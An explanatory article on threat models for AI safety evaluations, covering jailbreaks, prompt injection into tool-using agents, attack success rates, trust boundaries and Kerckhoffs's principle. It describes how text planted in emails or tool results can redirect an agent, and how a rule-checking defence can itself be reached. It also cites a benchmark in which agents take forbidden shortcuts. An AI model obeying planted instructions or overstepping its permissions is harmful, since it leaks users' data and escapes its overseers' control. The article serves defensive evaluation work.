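# Threat models in AI safety experiments: realistic, imagined and missing adversaries

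## What a threat model is and why a safety claim needs one

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about an adversary: what they want, what they know and what they can do. Computer security researchers have long used threat models, and researchers who test the safety of AI systems now write them too, though not always as carefully. The adversary, or attacker, is anyone or anything that the researchers assume is trying to make a safety measure fail. The safety measure, also called a defence or safeguard, may be a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on what users type, or a limit on what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) has permission to do.

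Suppose a paper reports that a new filter stops 99% of jailbreaks, which are inputs that users write to get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. The reader cannot tell from this figure alone whom the filter stops. The researchers may have tested it on a thousand old jailbreak prompts copied from the internet, or they may have hired specialists, explained the filter to them and given them a month to get past it. Either test could yield 99%, and a company deciding whether to rely on the filter would want to know which one it was.

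Real defences have had this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. The threat model specifies the conditions under which the defence should hold and exactly what it then guarantees. The paper divides assumptions about the adversary into goals, knowledge and capabilities. This division is close to standard, and the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), has nearly the same headings.

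The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong label or a particular one. Someone attacking a malware detector usually wants a malicious program to pass as harmless. For a chatbot, the goal is harder to define because "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. An attacker gains very little from answers to such prompts, so a filter that lets them through has hardly failed.

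The goal also depends on who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for its user. The user is often the victim, since the agent may leak private data or delete files. A filter that checks only what the user types misses the planted instructions, so an agent's user would learn nothing about prompt injection from a 99% score on jailbreaks.

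Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of access when describing an attacker's knowledge. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal states, while one with black-box access sees only what the system returns. Nasr and colleagues further separate black-box attackers who receive the model's probabilities for each next word from those who receive only finished text. Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. *AISA* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, explicitly assumes an attacker who does not know which defence, if any, is in place. Carlini and colleagues recommend the opposite assumption, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

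Capabilities are what the attacker can change, and by how much. They need some limit, because no defence can stop an attacker who can flip bits in the model's weights. Research on image classifiers settled early on a simple limit, which lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly, say by at most 8/255 of its range. Text has no such natural limit. A jailbreaker can write anything at any length, and can also retrain the model if its weights are available. Researchers can still set limits themselves. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences, covers both black-box and white-box attackers but excludes those who can see the training data, retrain the model, or write the opening words of its answer. Stating these exclusions lets readers judge them, and some may think they favour the defender too much.

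A threat model differs from a risk assessment, which estimates how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Two companies could run the same filter under the same threat model but face quite different risks if only one has users with a reason to attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that cost should be added as a separate dimension, because attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. Risk helps determine whether a defence is worth having. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are improbable and errors do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much to accept.

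A threat model covers everything that an adversary with the stated powers could try, including attacks that nobody has written yet, so a list of known attacks is not a threat model. Many developers of defences test against a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts that worked on some earlier model. This is a static evaluation, meaning that the attacks are chosen in advance and without regard to the defence. It shows how well the defence stops attacks that some people have already tried.

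### Why a claim without a threat model is untestable

Carlini and colleagues base their case for threat models on falsifiability, the requirement that some experiment could contradict a scientific claim. They argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defence tends to be either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

The 99% filter can fail in both ways. Suppose a critic gets a forbidden answer past it. The filter's developers can reply that the critic made too many attempts, knew too much about how the filter works, or got an answer that wasn't harmful. Because they set none of these limits beforehand, they can exclude any counterexample, and no experiment can count against their claim.

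Read literally, the claim covers jailbreaks by anyone using any means. A critic who has the model's weights can run the model with the filter switched off. Another can paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which Rando and colleagues give as an example of a trivial attack. Both critics would refute the claim without showing anything about the filter.

A testable version of the claim might be that a user who can only send messages, knows how the filter works and can make 100 attempts per request will get a usable answer to at most 1% of a named set of forbidden requests. This claim is narrower and much less impressive, but a critic knows what would disprove it. The critic must also stay within the claim's limits to disprove it. Carlini and colleagues argue that if the developers of an image defence claim robustness to changes with a total size (L2 norm) of at most 1.5,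 a successful attack that instead limits the largest change to any one pixel is useful research but does not break the defence.

A claim that a defence will stop attackers needs a boundary, because it covers attacks nobody has seen. One can object that language models do not allow such neat limits, since real attackers respect none. Rando and colleagues report a view that the field has simply moved from toy problems to the real one. They themselves think that, where the potential harm is clear, it is worthwhile to show that someone can manipulate a model even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with formal definitions. Working without an exact definition seems reasonable for attacks, where one working example proves that a weakness exists, but it is harder to justify for defences.

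### What an attack success rate measures

Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming increasingly produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The choice of unit matters a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that, despite the name, published rates usually give the share of goals reached, and each goal may have taken many attacks to reach.

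A threat model for jailbreaking can be defined formally by three components: a criterion s for whether an answer counts as a success, a distribution D of harmful requests, and conditions C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The quantity of interest, α, is the probability that an attack under C succeeds, according to s, on a request drawn from D. A measured success rate is only an estimate of α, so if two papers differ in s, D or C, their success rates estimate different quantities.

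Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method broke Llama 2 13B Chat on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. They sampled 392 answers to each request for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but took only one answer for GCG. The filter's 99% likewise doesn't show how well it would perform against repeated attempts. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 392 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. If instead one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, further attempts don't help the attacker.

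The judge, whether human or automated, also makes errors when scoring answers. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured success rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers truly break half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

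### Accidental failure and sought failure

Some failures are accidental, and others are caused on purpose. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check for errors. The checksum doesn't protect against someone who deliberately alters the message, because that person can compute a new one to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues would reserve "AI safety" for unintended harm and "AI security" for deliberate attack, but usage is unsettled, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety.

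The same distinction applies to the term "adversarial example". Many papers use it for an image with a tiny alteration that makes a classifier err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer an older and broader definition: an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the input itself can be ordinary, as long as an adversary supplied it.

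Average performance on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to performance on such inputs. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, Carlini and colleagues calculate. That failure rate may be good enough for a system that receives its inputs by chance, but an attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can send it repeatedly.

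Let f be a classifier, x an input with correct label y, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss, E[L(f(x), y)]. Robustness to an attacker who may move x by less than a distance ε is measured by E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum runs over every x′ within that distance of x. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a fair estimate of the average loss, but finding the maximum requires a search, and a weak search makes the system look safer than it is.

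It is safer to infer average-case reliability from worst-case robustness than the reverse. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary tries to make a system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that chance will not make it misbehave either. This holds only for the kinds of input the adversary could use. Gilmer and colleagues describe a stop-sign detector that resists invisible alterations but does worse on ordinary, unaltered signs, and they doubt that anyone should want it. For language models, Rando and colleagues think that developers may well be making progress on average-case failures, while worst-case robustness has barely improved.

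### Unstated, unrealistic and absent adversaries

An unstated threat model can mislead readers. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed defences for image classifiers and found that many papers did not clearly state the rules for the attacker. For well over fifty papers, the reviewers had to infer those rules from test procedures and informal remarks. Chouldechova and colleagues had the same problem with jailbreak papers, which often defined the success rate ambiguously and left its calculation out of the published code. An experiment with an unstated threat model may still be sound, but readers will tend to imagine their own attacker, probably a stronger one than was tested.

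A clearly stated adversary may still be imagined, meaning that its assumed powers or limits match nobody with a reason to attack the system. The attacker may be too limited, as in the standard self-driving car example, where it alters a stop sign so slightly that no human notices. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a real vandal could knock the sign over. The attacker may also be too powerful. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that all six attack types they examined were relevant in practice, but that researchers often assumed more queries to the model, or control over more of its training data, than companies tend to allow. Assuming too weak an attacker makes a defence look better than it is. Assuming too strong an attacker does not undermine a defence that survives it, but an attack that needs impossible access may threaten nobody.

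Some experiments have no adversary. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, where somebody is nearly always trying to avoid detection. One fault they looked for was an inappropriate threat model, meaning that the researchers had not considered attacks on the learning system itself. They found this fault, at least in part, in more than half of the papers. The error rate of a detector tested this way may be accurate only for malware collected before its writers had any reason to evade that detector.

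## How to write a threat model down

A written threat model can be short. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in a few paragraphs. It concerns AI agents that use tools and read text from strangers. They compare defences that work outside the model, where a separate program applies a set of rules to each action the agent tries to take. They explain that they state their threat model because people who disagree about whether a defence works often disagree about the threat model itself.

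The threat model starts with the assets to protect, which are the integrity of the agent's consequential actions, such as payments and sent messages, and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. It then labels every source of text as trusted or untrusted. The trusted sources are the developer's standing instructions to the model and, with some reservations, the user's requests. Web pages, documents, emails, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's saved memory are all untrusted. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source, knows the whole design, including the defence, and can keep revising the attack against the checking program in use. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the checking program.

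The last sentence matters as much as the others, because an attacker who could switch off the checking program would defeat every defence in the comparison. But the statement sets no limit on the attacker's effort and leaves out the measures of success, which the paper gives only later.

### Ten items to state

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's incoming email, searches their files and sends replies. The company defends it with a program that checks every outgoing message. For each item of the threat model, the table gives a vague wording and then one that a critic could use to design an attack.

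| Item | Vague wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | "The user's security" | "The contents of the user's private files" |
| Attacker's goal | "Make the assistant misbehave" | "Get the text of a private file sent to an address the user has not approved" |
| Knowledge of the defence | "A realistic attacker" | "Has read the checking program's code and rules" |
| Access | "Black-box" | "Can run their own copy of the assistant and watch what it does, but cannot see the weights" |
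| What the attacker can alter | "The input" | "The full text of emails to the user, but not the user's requests" |
| Budget | "Limited resources" | "40 hours of work and 500 trial emails to their own copy, then one email to the user" |
| Order of moves | Nothing | "We freeze the defence before the attacker starts work" |
| Trust boundary | "The system is secure" | "We trust the user, the weights and the checking program, and nothing that arrives by email" |
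| Success criterion | "An unsafe response" | "The mail server's log shows the file's text leaving the account" |
| Exclusions | "Other attacks are out of scope" | "We did not consider stolen passwords or misleading summaries shown to the user" |

Naming the asset determines whose loss counts. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' aims by the property of the system they damage: availability to users, integrity of outputs or privacy of data. For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions on harmful use. A defence can protect one property at the expense of another. If the email assistant shut down whenever a suspicious message arrived, the files would be safe, but anyone who could send it an email could disable it.

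The adversary can be the AI agent itself. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether agents take harmful shortcuts, names the agent as the threat actor and the safety limits on its behaviour as the assets. The researchers are concerned that an agent short of time or resources will take a forbidden action, even without malice, because it is the quickest way to finish the job. The same ten items apply, but "access" here means the tools the researchers give the agent.

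For human attackers, the goal is easier to specify if developers first work out how the harm would happen. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers of large general-purpose models, recommends writing a list of "threat profiles". Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each one, and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a state might both use a model to find software flaws automatically, but they would use the flaws differently.

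The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge leave out too much, so it is best to state knowledge of the defence separately. "Black-box" could describe someone who has read a filter's source code or someone who has never heard of the filter. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" in a wider sense, for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including those who know about its defences. They place "grey-box" attackers, who might know how a model is built but not its weights, between white-box and black-box.

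Attackers who know equally little about a system may differ greatly in what they can alter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) contrasts a user who can only send prompts with attackers who can add documents to the collection a model searches, control a web page or edit the descriptions of an agent's tools. The survey argues that comparisons between defences mislead readers when papers do not report these differences.

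Any limit on how the attacker can alter an input should follow from what the attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The stream must still show the match, but viewers want to watch it and will put up with obvious cropping. A threat model that allowed only invisible changes would miss the most likely attacks. Other attackers have no original to preserve and may be free to submit anything that looks genuine, anything that carries a required payload (a malicious program must still run), or anything at all.

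A threat model that gives the attacker a budget needs to state its unit. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which describes an automated jailbreak method, the attacker has a fixed number of attempts for each harmful behaviour. Each attempt is one call to the model, but a call may contain several turns of conversation. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) lets the attacker submit each request to the target only once, but the attacker may call other models while composing it. A reader told only that the attacker gets "one attempt" would underestimate the work behind the request.

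The same paper warns that its attack success rate, the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe, does not show that the responses are correct or that anybody could act on them. When the real harm is too dangerous to attempt, testers need a substitute task, and NIST advises choosing one at least as easy as the real task. If skilled testers fail at an easier substitute, that is some evidence that attackers would fail at the real task, whereas failure at a harder substitute would give developers very little evidence.

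Exclusions should name particular attackers or harms. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a program checking an agent's actions does not stop planted text whose only effect is a misleading summary. This tells a company whose staff act on such summaries that it needs another protection.

### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues describe a security test as a game between an attacker and a defender, and ask who moves first and whether either gets a second turn.

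Suppose the attacker has to move first and must choose a method for producing attacks without considering the defender's model. Any such method, however clever, produces inputs from a fixed probability distribution, Q. The defender can collect samples from Q and train a model to handle them, much as a spam filter learns from last month's spam.

If the defender moves first, the attacker can examine the finished model, f, and build attacks that depend on its parameters. The defender may retrain on those attacks, but retraining changes f. This changes the inputs that the attacker's method produces, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

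Let L(f, Q) be the average loss of model f on inputs from Q, where the defender chooses f and the attacker chooses Q, each as well as its options allow. When the attacker goes first, the loss is max over Q of min over f of L(f, Q), and when the defender goes first, it is min over f of max over Q of L(f, Q). The first quantity can never exceed the second, so the defender never does worse by going second. The difference can cover the whole range of possible losses. For example, a defender may be able to run only one of two filters, each of which always stops a different one of two attacks and never stops the other. The attack then always fails if the attacker commits first, because the defender picks the matching filter, and always succeeds if the defender commits first.

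In a static evaluation, the attacker moves first. Narisetty and colleagues object that most of the headline results for the agent defences they compare come from such tests. These results can support claims about attackers who move first, and the defences' developers should state that their claims are about such attackers.

Real attackers and defenders usually make more than two moves between them. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Biggio, Fumera and Roli that distinguishes reactive defenders, who adapt to current attacks, from proactive ones, who must anticipate them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can be reactive, since it can block a new jailbreak once it learns of it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies already downloaded, so any safeguard inside them has to withstand every later attack. For a chatbot on the company's servers, the threat model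 should specify how soon the company may respond, because that affects whether a new jailbreak gets past a filter for one afternoon or for six months.

### The trust boundary

The trust boundary is the line between the parts of a system that the adversary can touch and the parts that the researchers assume are safe. In the email example, it runs between the incoming messages and everything else. Two careful groups that draw the line in different places can reach opposite conclusions about the same defence. In June 2026, researchers who had defeated a method for auditing retrained models learned that its developers had drawn the boundary differently, assuming an attacker who could supply training data but not touch the weights.

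It's not always obvious which text an agent should trust. Most defences for agents trust whatever the user types, but an attacker may trick the user into pasting in hostile text, which then counts as the user's own. FIDES, one of the systems that Narisetty and colleagues discuss, treats text without a trust label as trusted, so any text a programmer forgot to label would be trusted by mistake. For every system they surveyed, they found too little explanation of how to assign these labels.

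Some tasks require untrusted text to influence an agent's actions, which the defence exists to prevent. For example, a user may ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. Some systems ask the user to approve the action first. The defence then depends partly on the user's judgement, and an attacker can try to manipulate the user directly or wait until the user is tired of reviewing requests.

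The defence may itself read untrusted text. Progent, one of the systems in the comparison, checks each action against a list of permissions, and a language model can revise the list after reading the results of earlier actions, which may contain text written by the attacker. The attacker can therefore reach a component that the threat model treats as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues used this route for their own test attack. Researchers drawing a trust boundary should check what each trusted component reads as well as who can change it.

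### The general form of a claim

With the items settled, developers can put a safety claim into a general form:

> For every adversary with goal G, knowledge K, access A and budget B, acting at time T, the probability of success on task set D is at most p, with a stated loss of usefulness.

G includes the asset and the criterion for success. A covers what the adversary can see and what they can alter, so it also sets the trust boundary. T gives the order of moves. Anything outside these limits is excluded. Chouldechova and colleagues' definition of a success rate covers most of this with the conditions C. Their α is the success probability of a particular attack, whereas p is an upper bound for all attacks.

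In symbols, let S be the set of adversaries within the limits, and let s(a, x) equal 1 if adversary a reaches the goal on task x and 0 otherwise. For a task x drawn from D, the claim is that

max over a in S of Pr[s(a, x) = 1] ≤ p.

Because the claim is about the maximum success rate in S, a single adversary in S whose success rate exceeds p refutes it, however many others have failed. A red team's success rate estimates Pr[s(a, x) = 1] for that team alone, and the highest rate in S may be much greater.

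The form also shows when two claims can be compared. If a filter stays within its limit against attackers who know how it works and have 500 attempts, it also does so against attackers who don't know and have 50, because S includes them too. But a 1% limit against uninformed attackers with 500 attempts doesn't imply a 1% limit against informed attackers with 50, or vice versa.

An average over D can hide a serious weakness. With 100 equally likely tasks, a filter can meet a 1% limit on its average failure rate and still fail every time on the most dangerous task. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends this breakdown for biological risks. It also recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have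 different safeguards on different platforms.

Stating a defence's drawbacks rules out trivial successes, such as a chatbot that brings p down to zero by refusing everything. In its report, GovAI asks developers to publish how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. For agents, Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring how many tasks the agent still completes compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs. Developers have to measure these drawbacks and attack success with the same settings. Otherwise they could use a strict filter for the security test and a lenient one for the usefulness test, and report a combination of security and usefulness that no customer can get.

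### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies have begun to ask for much of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The threat model belongs in the first step, where the institute suggests turning each rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. It says it is valuable to add which threat actors the developer has in mind and what the developer assumes. It also distinguishes between safeguards that stop people with access from eliciting harmful behaviour and safeguards that deny access altogether, such as account bans.

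The NIST draft on misuse, from January 2025, is more specific about tests. It asks developers to record, for each red-team exercise, the risk being addressed, the team's goal, and the team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. Developers should compare the team with a relevant attacker. If the team is weaker, they can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or an easier task. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and developers should say where it lacks information about the safeguards. NIST also suggests finding the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

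The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy provides vocabulary for these statements. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the setting, so the taxonomy gives developers no value for p.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2025, outlines one way to choose such numbers. It gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, in which a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters the result into a model of how far that effort would discourage real misuse, then compares the estimated risk with a threshold set in advance. This gives a reason for the budget in a claim, since some attackers will give up if an attack takes weeks. But the estimated risk also depends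 on how many people want to cause the harm and how persistent they are, and estimates of these are harder to check than a red team's results.

None of this is a settled standard. GovAI's report finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority for AI security. They wanted tests calibrated to particular adversaries. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. The case for such specifications doesn't depend on the ranking, though, because a buyer can hardly compare two red-team reports that assume different attackers.

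### Rewriting "our model is robust to jailbreaks"

Suppose a company makes this claim about a chatbot it runs on its own servers. The company's usage policy forbids cyber attacks. Following the UK institute's advice, the company first turns this rule into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the chatbot's help. The requirement identifies the harm but doesn't yet specify anything a critic could measure.

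The assets are other people's computers. The attacker wants a program that breaks into a computer through a particular publicly known flaw. The company chooses this goal because testers can check it without a human or automated judge. An attempt succeeds if the program takes control of an isolated test machine that has the flaw. The testers may not correct the program themselves, because a skilled tester could otherwise write most of it and credit the chatbot.

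The company then draws 200 flaws at random from a long list. The list contains only flaws for which the same model, with its safeguards off, can produce a working program. Without this condition, a low success rate might only mean that the model is bad at programming.

Ten security specialists play the attackers, each taking 20 flaws. They receive a full description of the refusal training and the filter, including the filter's code. They have ordinary paid accounts, so they can write any message and upload any file but cannot see or change the weights. They may spend up to eight hours and send up to 500 messages on each flaw. They may share what they learn and use other AI models to help write their messages. The exercise takes up to 1,600 hours, or four 40-hour weeks for each specialist.

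The company freezes the safeguards before handing over the description and keeps them frozen until the test ends. It also switches off account bans so that the test measures only the refusal training and the filter. It trusts its own servers and staff. It excludes attackers who steal or retrain the model, prompt injection, and every harm other than break-ins.

To measure the cost, the company fixes a list of 1,000 legitimate security questions that the model answers when its safeguards are off. The rewritten claim reads:

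> The attackers know our safeguards in full and have ordinary paid accounts, with eight hours and 500 messages per flaw. They may begin after we freeze the safeguards, and may share what they learn. They will have at most a 1% chance of obtaining a working program that exploits a flaw on our list. The same safeguards will block at most 20 of our 1,000 legitimate questions.

The company should also announce beforehand which results would count against the claim. If the probability is 1% for each flaw, the testers should succeed about twice in 200 tries. They could succeed three or four times by luck, but the chance of six or more successes is only about 1.6%. This holds even if the testers improve as they go, because the claim covers attackers who share what they learn. Six working programs would therefore be good grounds for rejecting the claim, and so would 21 blocked questions, whatever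 happened in the attacks.

If the testers obtain 14 programs, the company can improve the safeguards and test again on newly drawn flaws, or it can make a weaker claim. A critic who gets past the safeguards after a month's work on a single flaw has not refuted the claim, but customers may reasonably ask why the company chose a limit of eight hours.

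## Why the attacker should be assumed to know the defence

The company in the last example gave its ten testers a full description of the safeguards, including the filter's code. Few real attackers would have this information, and the company would probably have measured a lower success rate if it had told the testers nothing. The reason for telling them comes from nineteenth-century arguments about military ciphers.

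### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

Auguste Kerckhoffs, who thought the French army's ciphers were poor, listed six requirements for a military cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The key is a short piece of information, such as a word, that determines how the system scrambles a particular message. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement that the key be replaceable.

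By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, dictionaries or machines that people needed to use the system. The army had to keep its code dictionary secret, which largely restricted it to senior commanders. Even without treachery by junior staff, the enemy might capture a secret system in any battle if enough people carried it. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of a French commander, Suchet, and used it to help his side retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that the army could teach openly in its schools, even if neighbouring countries copied it.

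These requirements were for systems that an army would use indefinitely. He thought many ingenious schemes would be good enough for a brief exchange of letters between a few people.

The mathematician Claude Shannon made the idea precise in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations T₁, …, Tₘ, each of which turns a message into a cryptogram, with a probability pᵢ that the sender chooses Tᵢ. The key is the choice of i. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and every probability, but not the sender's choice. A system with only one transformation therefore has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse it just as the recipient does.

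Shannon expected the objection that real enemies often don't know the system. He answered that the enemy's doubt about the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy thinks eight ciphers are equally likely, for example, that doubt adds three bits to the key, which is little compared with the 128 bits of a common modern key. He also argued that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably discover it eventually. Security engineers call relying on the enemy's ignorance of the design "security through obscurity".

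### Do the premises hold for AI systems?

The argument for Kerckhoffs's principle has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers can learn how a defence works, because the design leaks or because they infer it.
2. Replacing a leaked design is expensive, while replacing a leaked key is cheap.
3. Defenders cannot tell when attackers have learned the design.
4. Security should therefore depend on the key alone.

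The designs of AI defences become known to outsiders. Academic researchers publish theirs, and companies publish outlines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse. The report lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. Employees and outside testers know more. Attackers can also learn about a filter by sending it messages and seeing which ones it blocks, though this may not reveal every detail, such as the filter's training data.

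Replacing a leaked design means developing, training and testing another defence. Training a new copy of the same defence is easier, but old attacks may still work on it. Carlini and colleagues explain that an adversarial input made for one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and training data. Blocking individual jailbreaks doesn't solve this, because attackers who know the design can look for others. Kerckhoffs himself was cautious about how easily keys can be replaced. He called the ability to change them at will essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on during a long campaign.

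Defenders are least able to detect a leak when the model is open-weight, because attackers can study their own copy of the defence without the developer seeing. A company that runs the model itself can look for suspicious messages and may notice people probing a filter, but it is much less likely to notice a former employee describing the filter to a friend.

The premises therefore hold fairly well for the general design of a defence, and less well for details stored only on the company's servers. They support designing and testing a defence as though attackers know how it works, but don't by themselves require anyone to publish it. The conclusion also depends on the defence having a key, which many AI defences don't obviously have.

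### What is the key of a learned defence?

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small amount of information secret on two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about the secret by querying the system. A third condition, implicit in cryptography, is that breaking the system should require the secret. If attackers can get past the defence without learning the secret, keeping it hidden gives no protection.

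A model's weights work poorly as a secret key. If they leak, replacing them means retraining the model, which is expensive for a large one. Attackers also may not need the exact weights, because attacks transfer between models.

A hidden system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is easy to replace because it is only text. But the model reads it with every request, and users can often get the model to repeat it, or can infer it from the model's behaviour. Attackers may not even need to know the prompt, since Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat models with defensive prompts and those that beat the same models without them.

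A secret test phrase looks more like a real key. The defender asks a model to repeat the phrase while it reads a suspect text, and takes a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text contains hostile instructions. A program can generate a new phrase for every text, so a leaked phrase is soon useless. However, attackers may not need the phrase, and the Data Sentinel experiment below provides some evidence on this question.

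A defence that makes random choices at run time can also satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that the defender draws afresh for each input, provided the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. They reject a single random vector v that the defender adds to every output. An attacker who sees y = f(x) + v and knows what f(x) should be can subtract f(x) from y to find v.

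Even fresh randomness may be worth little. Let r be the random choice, and let s(x, r) equal 1 if attack x succeeds against it and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows the design but not r can succeed with probability

max over x of Pr[s(x, r) = 1].

If r leaks before each attack, the probability rises to E[max over x of s(x, r)]. The increase is how much keeping r secret reduces the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt. Suppose the defender with two filters, each able to stop only one of two attacks, now picks a filter at random for each message. An attacker who knows this, but not which filter was picked, succeeds half the time. If the choice leaks, the attacker always succeeds, so secrecy lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. Over ten attempts, however, the attacker has a 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, chance of succeeding at least once even if each choice stays secret. Ten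 guesses at a random 128-bit key would still almost certainly fail, because each has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

Passwords and other account credentials are closer to a cryptographic key, since a company can revoke and replace them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) describes two versions of Claude with the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. Credentials can keep everyone else out of Mythos, even people who know exactly how the arrangement works, but they don't stop a Fable user from trying to get past Fable's safeguards.

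The intended reader of an encrypted message has a key that the enemy lacks, whereas a public chatbot's honest users and attackers use the same interface. A fixed filter on such a chatbot resembles Shannon's system with only one transformation. It has no key, so it must withstand people who know everything about it.

Some defences may work even when the attacker knows their design. Certain agents plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such agents out of their tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. Knowing the design would not help the attacker in those scenarios. However, these agents can do only a limited set of tasks, since many tasks require an agent to decide what to do after reading something.

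### Two defences that relied on a secret

Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked depend on information that the attacker supposedly lacks. Both are defences against prompt injection.

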